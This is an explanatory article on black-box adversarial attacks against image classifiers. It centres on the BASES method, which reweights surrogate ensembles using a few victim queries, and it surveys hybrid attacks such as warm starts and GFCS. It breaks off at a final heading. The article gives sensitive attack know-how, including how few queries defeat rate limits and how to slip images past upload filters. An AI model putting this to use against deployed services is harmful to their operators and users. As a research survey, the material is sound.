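# Black-box attacks that reweight an ensemble of surrogate models using a few queries to the victim

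## Background: attacking a model that can only be queried

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice, yet it can make a classifier label a photograph of a butterfly as a primate. Anyone with a full copy of the classifier can calculate such a change directly. But companies usually keep commercial classifiers on their own servers, where outsiders can only submit images and read the answers. Researchers call this the black-box setting, as opposed to the white-box setting, in which the attacker can see the whole model.

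The model under attack is the *victim model*, and each image the attacker submits to it is a *query*. Attackers without inside access have long had two options. In a *transfer attack*, they build the adversarial image on a *surrogate model*, a substitute they have full access to, and then submit it to the victim. In a *query attack*, they query the victim repeatedly and use its answers to adjust the image. A *hybrid attack* combines surrogates and queries, and some recent ones need very few queries.

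### Labels, scores and the size of the change

A classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each category. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the most probable category becomes the predicted label. Services differ in how much of this they reveal. An attacker with *score access* sees the confidence scores, while one with *hard-label access* sees only the top label. One intermediate case was Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned at most ten labels per image, with scores that did not add up to 1. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) attacked this service.

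An *untargeted attack* succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label. A *targeted attack* succeeds only if the victim gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder when there are 999 possible wrong labels.

The *perturbation budget* is the largest change the attacker may make, usually a cap on the change to any single pixel value. A common cap is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, which lets a pixel value of 100 end up anywhere from 84 to 116. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) both use this cap, while other papers allow only 8. A budget of 16 allows every change that a budget of 8 does, and more, so success rates at different budgets are not directly comparable.

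### Following the gradient

Suppose first that the attacker does hold the model. The attacker picks a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and computes its gradient: for every pixel value, how much a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then changes the image in many small steps:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta^{t} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^{t}), y^{*})\right)\right)$$

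Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the original image, $\delta^{t}$ the change after $t$ steps, $y^{*}$ the target label and $\lambda$ the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ trims any change that exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that attackers who use only gradients are unlikely to do much better than projected gradient descent (PGD). They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that this evidence was not proof, but PGD became the standard benchmark attack.

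A convenient choice of loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). In the form that Cai and colleagues use, with $z_j$ for the logit of category $j$, this margin loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(\max_{j \neq y^{*}} z_j - z_{y^{*}},\; -\kappa\right)$$

The loss is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target label's logit. If the target "primate" has a logit of 6 and "butterfly" has the highest at 9, the loss is 3 and the attack has not yet succeeded. If a later version of the image raises "primate" to 9 and lowers "butterfly" to 7, the loss is −2 and the attack has succeeded. The loss cannot fall below $-\kappa$, so if $\kappa$ is 5, the attacker gains nothing by increasing the target's lead beyond 5.

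The sign of the formula's value shows whether the attack has worked. The formula needs only the model's outputs, so an attacker with score access can evaluate it on the victim without seeing a gradient. Even when a query fails, the attacker can tell how close it came to succeeding. Probabilities work as well as logits, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

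### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack runs PGD or a similar method on a surrogate model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the setting as one where the attacker makes no queries to the victim while creating the image and submits only the finished image. This leaves the victim's owner very little to notice, but the attack is unreliable. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of adversarial images that transfer to another model can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

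An adversarial image made on one model is much more likely to fool another if the attacker will accept any wrong label than if the attacker wants a specific one. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used 100 images and five ImageNet classifiers, crafting adversarial images on each classifier and testing them on the other four. Untargeted images fooled the other models 61% to 95% of the time, while targeted images produced the chosen label 0% to 4% of the time.

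Methods have improved considerably since then. Wang and colleagues ran many transfer attacks through the same tests. The strongest targeted method, L2T, transforms the image before each gradient calculation. Using only the convolutional network ResNet-50 as a surrogate, it produced the target label on four transformers (a newer family of architectures), with success rates from 41.5% to 93.6%. Most other methods stayed below 25% on the hardest of the four. A chosen label can therefore transfer, but the attacker cannot tell beforehand whether the success rate on a given victim will be near 40% or 90%, and cannot repair an image that fails.

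### Why several surrogates work better than one

The usual remedy is to attack a *surrogate ensemble*, a fixed set of surrogates, using one combined loss. Each surrogate has an *ensemble weight*, a non-negative number that sets how much its loss counts. The weights add up to 1, and most earlier work makes them equal.

Liu and colleagues (2016) crafted images on four of their classifiers and tested them on the fifth, which assigned the target label 11% to 46% of the time. The changes were large by current standards, with a root-mean-square size of about 30 on the 0 to 255 scale, whereas a cap of 16 per pixel limits that size to at most 16. The ensemble's advantage also held on Clarifai, a commercial tagging service whose models, training data and label set the researchers did not know. Clarifai returned labels close to the target for 18% of the images made on an ensemble, compared with 2%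 of those made on a single model.

Their explanation was that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. The geometry they measured only partly supports this. The gradients of different models were almost perpendicular, so the best direction for attacking one model has little to do with the best direction for attacking another. But the boundaries of the regions where the models gave the correct label lined up well.

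Later work treats transfer as a generalization problem, with the surrogates as training data and the victim as the unseen test case. An image crafted on one surrogate is then like a model fitted to a single data point. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, using ensembles of up to 64 surrogates at a budget of 8. Targeted success grew with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. Their supporting theorem assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from one population of models. They concede that public ImageNet models don't meet this assumption, so only the measurements support the trend.

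The mix of models matters along with the number. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, define a transferability error: the gap in average loss, over all models of a given kind, between the attacker's image and the most transferable image possible. For a squared-error loss they prove that

$$\text{transferability error} = \text{constant} - \text{vulnerability} - \text{diversity}$$

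Vulnerability is the loss of the averaged model on the image, and diversity is the variance of the individual models' predictions. An attacker wants both to be high, but raising one tends to lower the other.

Using more surrogates still helps against much newer systems. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), an attack on models that take both images and text succeeded 81.4% of the time with three surrogates, and the rate fell to as low as 60.0% as the ensemble shrank to two and then one.

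Using an ensemble does not guarantee that an attack will transfer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a standard untargeted attack fooled the four transformers 14.5% to 28.1% of the time with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and 32.2% to 67.5% of the time with four convolutional surrogates. A plain ensemble attack with a chosen target label succeeded on the same transformers less than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues recommend adapting the weights instead of keeping them equal, but their average untargeted success rates barely support this: 66.8% for the plain ensemble, and 67.1% and 65.3% for two methods that adjust the weights. Both methods set the weights without feedback from the victim, which may be why adjusting them helps so little.

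### Attacking through queries alone

A query attack gets its information from the victim itself. Without access to the gradient, the attacker can approximate it by making small changes to the image and measuring how the score changes. Doing this one pixel value at a time is impractical because a color image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. At two queries per value, estimating a single gradient takes over half a million queries.

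Ilyas and colleagues nudged the whole image at once, using random noise patterns $u_i$. For each pattern they queried the image with the noise added and with it subtracted, and they weighted the pattern by the difference in the target label's probability $P$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P(y^{*}\mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(y^{*}\mid x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of patterns and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Patterns that raise the target's probability get more weight in the estimate $\hat{g}$, which the attacker then uses in PGD in place of the true gradient. On 1,000 ImageNet images, this attack reached 99.2% targeted success with a median of 11,550 queries, while earlier methods had needed on the order of millions. The median rose to 49,624 queries when the victim returned only the top label and its score, and to about 2.7 million when it returned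 only the label.

These figures are from 2018, and query attacks now need far fewer queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) measured a median of 328 queries for RayS, an attack that needs only hard labels, at a perturbation budget of 8. But that attack was untargeted, and 328 queries is still a lot for one image.

### Putting the two together

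Among the older approaches, transfer attacks don't use the victim's answers, and query attacks search the space of all possible images from scratch, without using what the attacker could learn from other image classifiers. Cai and colleagues point out that the number of queries grows with the number of variables the attacker has to search over, and that surrogates can make the number of variables very small. Their method, BASES, searches over 20 ensemble weights instead of the pixel values. In their main ImageNet tests, it reached over 95% targeted success with three or fewer queries on average. Other hybrid attacks still adjust the image directly, but use surrogates to find a starting point or promising directions.

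Another reason to combine the two routes is that they seem to exploit opposite properties of the victim. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied the learning rate, the size of the steps a model takes in training. Lowering it improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. They also found settings that help against both, but a defender who tunes against only one route may well make the other easier.

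### What a query costs

In *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) say that rate limits, money, and the wish to avoid suspicion restrict how many queries an attacker makes in practice. Money is the weakest of these limits. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a Clarifai service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, a million queries cost $2,400, but their median attack costs less than $30 per image, and three queries cost less than a cent.

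Rate limits cost the attacker time, and exposure can cost the attacker the account. Debenedetti and colleagues consider a filter that screens uploads to a social network for forbidden images. An upload that passes costs next to nothing. An upload that the filter catches may lead to a suspension. They therefore write the attacker's bill as

$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

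with a small base cost $c_0$ for every query and a much larger cost $c_{\text{flagged}}$ for each one that the filter catches. In the existing attacks they measured, about half or more of all queries fell into the expensive category. An attack that takes thousands of queries would thus set off the filter many hundreds of times. An attack that gets through on its third attempt has set it off twice.

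A *query budget*, a cap on the number of inputs the attacker may submit for one image, is a real obstacle to the older query attacks. It is much less clear how much a cap helps against an attack that needs only three queries. Keeping the model secret prevents the attacker from computing its gradient, but the attacker can use surrogates to compute a substitute. Some researchers read the published results as showing that rate limits and secrecy now protect very little. Others think that a service that monitors its queries can still stop such attacks, or that the published query counts come from tests that were much easier for the attacker than a real service would be.

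## How the search over surrogate weights works

In BASES, the attacker computes the pixel values on the surrogates, without querying the victim, and uses the victim's responses only to set the surrogates' weights. The first image comes from the plain ensemble attack, with equal weights. If the victim assigns it the target label, the attack ends. Otherwise, the attacker changes the weights, computes a new image and submits it. Cai and colleagues observe that images made on an ensemble often fool every surrogate whatever the weights are, yet may still fail on the victim. The attacker can therefore make many images that fool the surrogates, and needs the victim's responses to choose among them. With a single surrogate, the attacker would have no weights to change if the image failed.

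### Two nested problems

Cai and colleagues write the attack as one minimization inside another. The inner problem produces the image. For a given set of weights $w = (w_1, \dots, w_N)$, the attacker looks for the image that makes the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses as small as possible:

$$x^{*}(w) = \arg\min_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathcal{L}(f_i(x'), y^{*})$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th surrogate, $y^{*}$ is the target label and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as the margin loss. The "arg min" is the image $x'$ that minimizes the sum among images within the perturbation budget around the original. Different weights generally give different images, so the result is a function of $w$.

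The outer problem chooses the weights. The attacker wants the set whose image gives the lowest loss on the victim:

$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\, \mathcal{L}_v(f_v(x^{*}(w)), y^{*})$$

where $f_v$ is the victim and $\mathcal{L}_v$ is the loss calculated from its answers. Mathematicians call an arrangement of this kind bilevel optimization.

Solving the inner problem takes computing time on the attacker's own hardware but no queries. The outer problem requires queries because the attacker has no formula for how the victim's loss depends on the weights. To learn the loss for each set of weights, the attacker has to compute the image and submit it to the victim.

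Cai and colleagues call the routine for the inner problem a perturbation machine. It takes an image and a set of weights, runs PGD on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses, and returns an adversarial image. The number of steps is fixed, so the result only approximates the true minimum. The researchers combine losses rather than logits or probabilities because losses worked best in their tests and also suit tasks other than classification.

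### How the weights change the image

To see what the weights do, suppose an image has only two pixel values and each surrogate's loss is the squared distance between the attacker's change and the change that works best on that surrogate. The weighted sum of the losses is then smallest at the weighted average of the surrogates' best changes. If those changes are (12, 0), (0, 12) and (12, 12), equal weights give (8, 8), while weights of 0.167, 0.417 and 0.417 give (7, 10). The allowed weights let the attacker reach any point in the triangle whose corners are the three best changes, but no point outside it.

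Real losses are much less regular, and PGD uses only the sign of each entry in the weighted sum of gradients, so the image is closer to the result of a weighted vote on each pixel value than to a simple average. Suppose the gradients of three surrogates for one pixel value are 2, −1 and −0.5. With equal weights of 1/3, the weighted sum is about 0.17, so PGD lowers the pixel value. With weights of 0.167, 0.417 and 0.417, the sum is about −0.29, so PGD raises it.

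If all the surrogates' gradients have the same sign at a pixel value, no choice of weights can reverse the direction of the step there. Where the signs differ and the weighted sum is close to zero, a slight change in the weights can reverse the step, moving the pixel value a full step the other way. Small changes in the weights can therefore noticeably alter parts of the image. The near-perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues measured in 2016 suggest that surrogates disagree about many pixel values, and that the weights can therefore affect the direction of many steps.

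Once the target label leads by $\kappa$ on a surrogate, that surrogate's margin loss is flat, so its gradient is zero and it stops affecting the PGD update. If a single image minimized every surrogate's loss, it would minimize the weighted sum for any weights. The weights would then affect only which of many equally good images PGD reached. They matter most when the perturbation budget forces a trade-off, so that lowering one surrogate's loss raises another's.

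### The loop

The search itself is short:

1. The attacker gives each of the $N$ surrogates a weight of $1/N$, computes the image and submits it. If the victim returns the target label, the attack ends.
2. Otherwise the attacker picks one surrogate, either in a fixed cycle or at random, and makes two new sets of weights. One raises that surrogate's weight by a step $\eta$, and the other lowers it by $\eta$.
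3. The attacker rescales both sets so that no weight is negative and each set adds up to 1. The rescaling changes the other surrogates' weights too.
4. The attacker computes an image for each set and submits both. If either works, the attack ends.
5. If neither works, the attacker compares the victim's two losses, keeps the set of weights with the lower one, and returns to step 2 with another surrogate.

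Changing one variable at a time like this is called coordinate descent. The comparison in step 5 requires access to the victim's scores. If the victim returns only a label, the attacker has no loss to compare and needs a variant of the attack.

The inner routine also accepts a starting change as an input, and the loop stores the winning change along with the winning weights, so the attacker can continue from the best image so far instead of starting again from the original photograph. A new query then differs from the last one in both the weights and the number of PGD steps the image has been through, which makes it harder to tell which of the two caused a later query to succeed.

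The same loop works on other kinds of model with few changes. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) applies it to object detectors and to models that label every pixel of an image. The attack alternates between computing an image and changing one weight, until the victim gives the desired output. The main change is to the starting weights, which compensate for the large differences in loss scale between detectors.

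### An example with three surrogates

The following toy example uses three surrogates and a step of 0.2. The victim's losses are invented, but the weights follow from the loop's rules. The original photograph shows a butterfly, and the target label is "primate".

The first image, made with weights of one third each, fails. The victim's loss is 3.0, meaning its logit for "butterfly" is still 3 higher than its logit for "primate".

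The attacker starts with surrogate 1. Raising its weight from 0.333 to 0.533 and dividing all three weights by their sum, 1.2, gives (0.444, 0.278, 0.278). Lowering its weight to 0.133 instead and dividing by the new sum, 0.8, gives (0.167, 0.417, 0.417). The attacker computes an image with each set of weights and submits both to the victim. The loss is 3.6 for the first image and 1.4 for the second. Surrogate 1 is apparently a poor match for this victim, and the attacker keeps the second set of weights.

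The search next adjusts the weight of surrogate 2, which is now 0.417. Raising it gives 0.167, 0.617 and 0.417, which rescale to (0.139, 0.514, 0.347). Lowering it gives 0.167, 0.217 and 0.417, which rescale to (0.208, 0.271, 0.521). The image from the raised weight fails with a loss of 2.1. The image from the lowered weight has a loss of −0.6, so "primate" has the highest logit and the attack succeeds.

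| Query | Weights | Victim's loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 3.0 | Fails |
| 2 | (0.444, 0.278, 0.278) | 3.6 | Fails |
| 3 | (0.167, 0.417, 0.417) | 1.4 | Fails, weights kept |
| 4 | (0.139, 0.514, 0.347) | 2.1 | Fails |
| 5 | (0.208, 0.271, 0.521) | −0.6 | Succeeds |

The attacker never adjusted surrogate 3 directly. Its weight rose from 0.333 to 0.521 because the other two weights fell and the total had to stay at 1. Cai and colleagues illustrate a similar path with a triangle in which each corner puts all the weight on one surrogate, the center stands for equal weights, and colors show the victim's loss at every point in between. The search there also starts at the center and moves toward the third surrogate.

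The published versions of the method differ on what to do when both new sets of weights are worse than the old one. Suppose the starting loss was 3.0 and queries 2 and 3 gave losses of 3.6 and 3.2. In the August 2022 preprint, Cai and colleagues keep the best of all three sets, so the attacker would stay at equal weights and move on to surrogate 2. In their November 2022 revision, they compare only the two new sets, so the attacker would switch to the one with a loss of 3.2. The earlier rule never accepts a higher loss, but it can get stuck when no change to a single weight helps. The later rule always changes the weights, so it may abandon a good set for a worse one. Both rules use the same number of queries, because the attacker already knows the loss for the old weights. In the example above, they lead to the same five queries.

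The step of 0.2 makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but Cai and colleagues used 0.005. With 20 surrogates, every weight starts at 0.05, so a step moves one weight to about 0.055 or 0.045 and changes the other 19 by about half a percent. Even after the attacker has adjusted all 20 weights once, the largest is at most about a quarter larger than the smallest, so in practice the search stays close to equal weights.

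### Counting the queries

The first image costs one query and every update costs two, so an attack that completes $k$ updates has used

$$1 + 2k$$

queries. The toy example completed two updates and used five. An attacker who submits the images one at a time can save a query if the first of the last pair works. One full pass, in which the attacker adjusts each surrogate once, costs 9 queries with four surrogates, 21 with ten and 41 with twenty.

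Cai and colleagues report an average of three queries or fewer for a targeted attack, far fewer than a full pass requires. An attack that uses exactly three queries has completed a single update, which tries one surrogate's weight in both directions and leaves the other 19 untested.

An average of three queries per successful image can hide a wide spread. The average would be three if half of the successful images took one query and the other half took five, or if 80% took one and the remaining 20% took eleven. But every attack takes at least one query, so at most one success in 20 could have needed 41 queries or more. The attacker therefore rarely tries changing every surrogate's weight before the attack succeeds.

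A query cap has little effect on the attack unless it is very low. A cap of 41 queries per image allows a full pass over 20 surrogates, and a cap of five still allows two updates. Even with a cap of one, the attacker can still use the equal-weight image, which is an ordinary transfer attack.

### Why so few queries can be enough

Cai and colleagues attribute the low counts mainly to the size of the search space. Earlier hybrid attacks had already reduced it a great deal. *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of black-box attacks, groups BASES with these earlier methods, in which a surrogate narrows down the directions that the attacker has to try. *BlackboxBench* (2023) lists among them P-RGF, which uses a surrogate's gradient to guide its estimate of the victim's. The attacks differ in what they search over:

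| Attack | What the attacker varies | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | Random directions in a reduced image space, guided by a surrogate's gradient | 7,500 |
| TREMBA | The input code of a network trained on surrogates to generate image changes | 1,568 |
| ODS | Directions defined by the surrogates' logits | 1,000 |
| BASES | The ensemble weights | 20 |

Strictly speaking, BASES with 20 surrogates has 19 free dimensions, because the last weight follows from the other 19. Measuring the slope of the victim's loss in every direction, at two queries per dimension, would take 15,000 queries in the largest of these spaces and 40 in the smallest. None of the attacks measures every direction before moving, so these numbers indicate the size of each space, not the number of queries each attack needs.

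A small search space is useful only if it contains images that fool the victim. In BASES, whatever the weights, the inner routine has already optimized the image to produce the target label on up to 20 different classifiers, so Cai and colleagues describe their search space as dense with adversarial perturbations. A space made of mixtures of 20 random noise patterns would have the same number of dimensions, but it would almost certainly contain no image that the victim labels "primate".

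The density of successful adversarial images in the search space probably matters more than the number of dimensions. An attacker who succeeds after three queries has explored only one dimension out of 20, and could have done the same in a space of 1,000. The attacker needs a first image that is already close enough to working that a slight change will fool the victim. The small number of dimensions becomes important for harder images, where the search adjusts the weights of a large part of the ensemble.

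A year before BASES, *Consistency Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black Box Adversarial Attacks in Low Dimensional Spaces* (Yuan, 2021) fitted a linear combination of surrogates to the victim so that the combination could stand in for it. The method queries the victim with images that have random blocks masked out, then uses the answers to train the surrogates to resemble the victim. BASES has a much easier goal because the attacker doesn't need to imitate the victim. The weights only have to produce one image that works, and the weighted ensemble may match the victim poorly on other images. But what the attacker learns applies only to that image, and the algorithm starts again from equal weights for the next one.

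### How much the search itself contributes

Coordinate descent is crude because it changes one weight at a time, by a fixed step, and ignores most of the information in the victim's scores. An attacker with access to the victim's internals would in principle do better by calculating exactly how the victim's loss changes with each weight and adjusting all the weights at once.

To test how much exact gradients from the victim would help, Cai and colleagues compared their search with one that used those gradients to update the weights. They ran both on 100 images with 4, 10 and 20 surrogates, where the smaller ensembles were the first 4 and the first 10 models on their list of 20. The two searches had about the same success rates. Their published code has separate programs for finding weights through queries and for learning them with white-box access.

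The result appears to mean that hiding the victim's gradient barely hinders this attacker. Two scores per update worked as well as full knowledge of the victim's internals, at least for choosing weights. The result also suggests that using the queries more cleverly would not make the attack succeed on many of the images where BASES fails.

With only 100 images, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a modest advantage for the exact gradient could have gone unnoticed. The two methods would also score alike if the weights hardly mattered. When the equal-weight image succeeds immediately, no search takes place, so the result doesn't help compare the methods. The tests with four surrogates are more informative because a smaller ensemble normally produces a weaker first image, which makes success depend more on the search.

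A more direct test is to keep the weights fixed. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) divided attacks of this type into the same two parts, an attack on the surrogates and a refinement based on queries, and tested what the second part adds. They compared the attacks with a simple baseline that weights the surrogates equally and queries the victim only to check whether an image has worked. They found that using the victim's answers to refine the attack brought little or no benefit across 17 settings, and they report that it never improved on the baseline.

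The details of BASES make this result less surprising. With a step of 0.005, the weights barely change in the first few queries. Each query also lets the attacker try a slightly different image, which has been optimized further if the attacker continues from the previous one. The extra attempt or the extra optimization could turn a failure into a success without any help from the victim's scores. BASES is also likely to start from a stronger image because its ensemble is larger. In a list of eight such attacks, Brau and colleagues give 20 surrogates for BASES and between 3 and 10 for the others.

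The results of the exact-gradient test and the equal-weight baseline are consistent. If the equal-weight image usually works or nearly works, then better information about the weights will add little, and so will the information that BASES already collects. The low published query counts would then be mostly due to the ensemble, and would depend heavily on which surrogates the attacker has. Withholding scores would also protect the victim model less, because the attacker wouldn't need them.

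### What the attacker gives up

Searching over weights excludes most of the possible images. From a given starting point, 20 surrogates can produce only a set of images with at most 19 dimensions, inside a space that has one dimension for every pixel value. If no image in this set fools the victim, the search will fail however many queries the attacker makes. A query attack that searches over pixel values directly could in principle find any image within the perturbation budget, given enough queries.

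In the simplified case with two pixel values, the attacker could reach only the triangle between (12, 0), (0, 12) and (12, 12). If the victim gave the target label only near (−5, −5), no set of weights would lead there. Starting each step from the previous image loosens this restriction somewhat, because the result then depends on the earlier weights as well as the final ones. But every step still follows the surrogates' gradients, and the victim's answers never add another direction.

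Adding surrogates enlarges the set of possible images, and different kinds of surrogate should enlarge it more than near-copies. Cai and colleagues chose their 20 surrogates from many families of ImageNet classifiers in Torchvision, a public library that offered 56 at the time. Nineteen are convolutional networks, and one is a transformer. But a larger ensemble takes longer to search. With 64 surrogates, a full pass would take 129 queries, and every image would require gradients from all 64.

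The small step further limits which images the search can reach within its query budget. Suppose the victim is a transformer that can be fooled only by an image generated mostly from the ensemble's one transformer. With a step of 0.005, raising that surrogate's weight from 0.05 to 0.5 takes about 130 updates, or some 260 queries, even if the attacker adjusts no other weight. The ensemble can produce such an image, but finding it takes far more queries than a budget of a few dozen allows. A larger step would take fewer queries, but it would make the search coarser for victims that need only a slight adjustment. If the ensemble cannot produce a working image under any weighting, the attacker has to use the victim's answers to change the pixel values directly.

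## Refining the perturbed image directly with queries

In *image refinement*, the attacker uses the victim's outputs to change the pixel values directly. Surrogates still provide a starting image, directions to try, or a rough prediction of the victim's scores. Reported query counts range from a median of four to averages in the tens of thousands.

### Starting from a failed transfer image

When a transfer attack fails, the image it produced may still be close to working. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) uses such images as starting points for query attacks. The attacker runs 100 steps of PGD on an equally weighted ensemble and submits the result to the victim. If the victim does not return the target label, a query attack continues from that image instead of from the original photograph. The perturbation budget still limits the image's distance from the original photograph.

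The idea relies on the 2016 finding by Liu and colleagues that the decision boundaries of different models lie in similar places. An image that has crossed the surrogates' boundaries should therefore be closer to the victim's boundary than the original photograph is, even if it has not crossed the victim's.

Suya and colleagues tried this with two query attacks. NES, the 2018 method of Ilyas and colleagues, estimates the gradient from random noise patterns. AutoZOOM makes similar estimates but searches a compressed version of the image. The first tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, with three small convolutional networks as surrogates. The target was always the label to which the victim model assigned the lowest probability. With AutoZOOM, the number of queries per successful attack fell from 1,203 to 276.

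Much of that saving came from plain transfer. Nearly 64% of the starting images fooled the victim immediately, using one query each. For the remaining images, the number of queries per success fell from 2,143 to 781, so a better starting point alone saved about 64%.

The gain on ImageNet was smaller. Only 3.4% of the starting images transferred, and the average number of queries per success with NES fell by 23%, from 18,797 to 14,430. Both averages exceed the cap of 10,000 queries per image that the paper gives for ImageNet, so the cap cannot have applied as described. A warm start reduces the number of steps needed, but NES still has to estimate a gradient over all the pixel values at every step. The benefit also nearly disappeared against most victims trained to resist attacks, unless the surrogates had been trained similarly.

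Suya and colleagues also tried to improve the surrogates during the attack by retraining them on the victim's outputs. On handwritten digits, this further reduced the number of queries AutoZOOM needed, from 282 to 194. On CIFAR-10, however, the share of images that transferred dropped from 65.6% to 19.7%, and the number of queries rose from 276 to 459. Suya and colleagues suspect that the images from a query attack are too similar to one another to be good training data.

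### Choosing which images to attack

Some images are much easier to attack than others. When Suya and colleagues ran NES from warm starts on 100 ImageNet images, the attack took an average of 14,828 queries, but the easiest tenth of the images that had not transferred took only 1,522 on average. An attacker who needs ten successes on any images should therefore start with the easy ones, though it is difficult to identify them with few queries.

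Their solution, seed ordering (a seed is an original photograph), has two phases. The attacker first crafts a transfer image from every photograph and ranks the images by how many surrogates they fool, breaking ties in favor of those that needed fewer PGD steps. The attacker submits each image once, in that order, and keeps any that fool the victim. These queries also reveal the victim's loss on every image that failed. In the second phase, the attacker runs the query-intensive attack on the failures, starting with the lowest loss.

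The table gives the total number of queries for a targeted AutoZOOM attack with warm starts on 100 ImageNet images. The last column shows how many queries the attack would have needed if the attacker had known in advance which images were easiest.

| Successes wanted | Random order | Two-phase order | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,046 | 28 | 1 |
| 2 | 45,136 | 39 | 2 |
| 5 | 135,406 | 18,351 | 3,992 |
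| 10 | 285,855 | 78,844 | 34,949 |

For ten successes, the ordering saved 72% of the queries. The first few successes need almost no queries because about three of the hundred images transfer. After that, each further success requires a full query attack, which takes far more queries.

The benefit of ordering seeds by the victim's loss depended on the warm starts. When the query attack began from the original photographs, the first success took 32,490 queries with this ordering, compared with 22,178 with a random order. Suya and colleagues suggest that the models fit natural photographs so closely that the loss on a photograph is a poor guide to how hard it will be to attack. Seed ordering also does not help an attacker who has to alter one particular photograph.

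### Using the surrogates' gradients as directions

A warm start uses the surrogates only once, at the beginning. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, use them at every step. Their attack is called GFCS, for "gradient first, coimage second". In its untargeted form it works as follows:

1. The attacker notes the victim's top label and its runner-up, picks a surrogate at random, and computes the direction that would most increase the runner-up's score relative to the top label's on that surrogate.
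2. The attacker moves the image a fixed distance in that direction, trims the change to the perturbation budget and submits the result. If the gap between the victim's two scores narrows, the attacker keeps the new image and returns to step 1 with all the surrogates available again. If not, the attacker tries the opposite direction.
3. If neither direction helps, the attacker tries the next surrogate.
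4. If every surrogate has failed, the attacker uses random combinations of class-score gradients until one of them helps, and then returns to step 1.

In step 4, the attacker picks a surrogate $f$, draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of its 1,000 class scores, and follows the gradient of the weighted sum:

$$q = \frac{\nabla_x\left(w^{\top} f(x)\right)}{\left\lVert \nabla_x\left(w^{\top} f(x)\right)\right\rVert_2}$$

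Here $w$ is the list of random weights, and dividing by the length makes every direction equally long. These random directions are much more useful than random noise. The image has well over 100,000 pixel values, while the surrogate has only 1,000 outputs. Close to the current image, where the surrogate is approximately linear, at most 1,000 independent directions affect those outputs. The space they span is the coimage in the attack's name, and random noise lies almost entirely outside it. If the victim responds to similar features, most random noise will have little effect on the victim either.

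Lord and colleagues tested GFCS on 2,000 ImageNet images per victim. They limited the root-mean-square change across the whole image to about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, rather than limiting the change to each pixel. The first three columns below are for a single surrogate, ResNet-152.

| Victim | Median queries | Success | Success without the fallback | Success without the fallback, four surrogates |
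|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.9% | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.9% | 75.9% | 96.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.6% | 38.3% | 80.2% |

Without the fallback in step 4, an attacker with one surrogate gets stuck as soon as that surrogate's gradient fails in both directions. This happens much less often with four surrogates.

The fallback also works well by itself. With only random combinations of class-score gradients and the same step length, Lord and colleagues measured medians of 15, 11 and 36 queries on the three victims, with success rates of at least 98.5%. So the loss gradients mainly reduce the number of queries, and most of the high success rate comes from the fallback. The step length mattered even more. An earlier attack that used the same random combinations took steps a tenth as long, and its medians were 117, 92 and 275 queries. Some of the apparent progress in this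 field may therefore come from better settings rather than better methods.

The medians also reflect only the easier half of the images. Lord and colleagues avoid averages because a minority of images take far longer. For images that need the fallback, it typically uses about ten times as many queries as the loss gradients do. Their main results are also for untargeted attacks. In a targeted test with four surrogates and a random target label for each of 1,000 images, more than half of the images needed the fallback.

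### How nearly perpendicular gradients can still help

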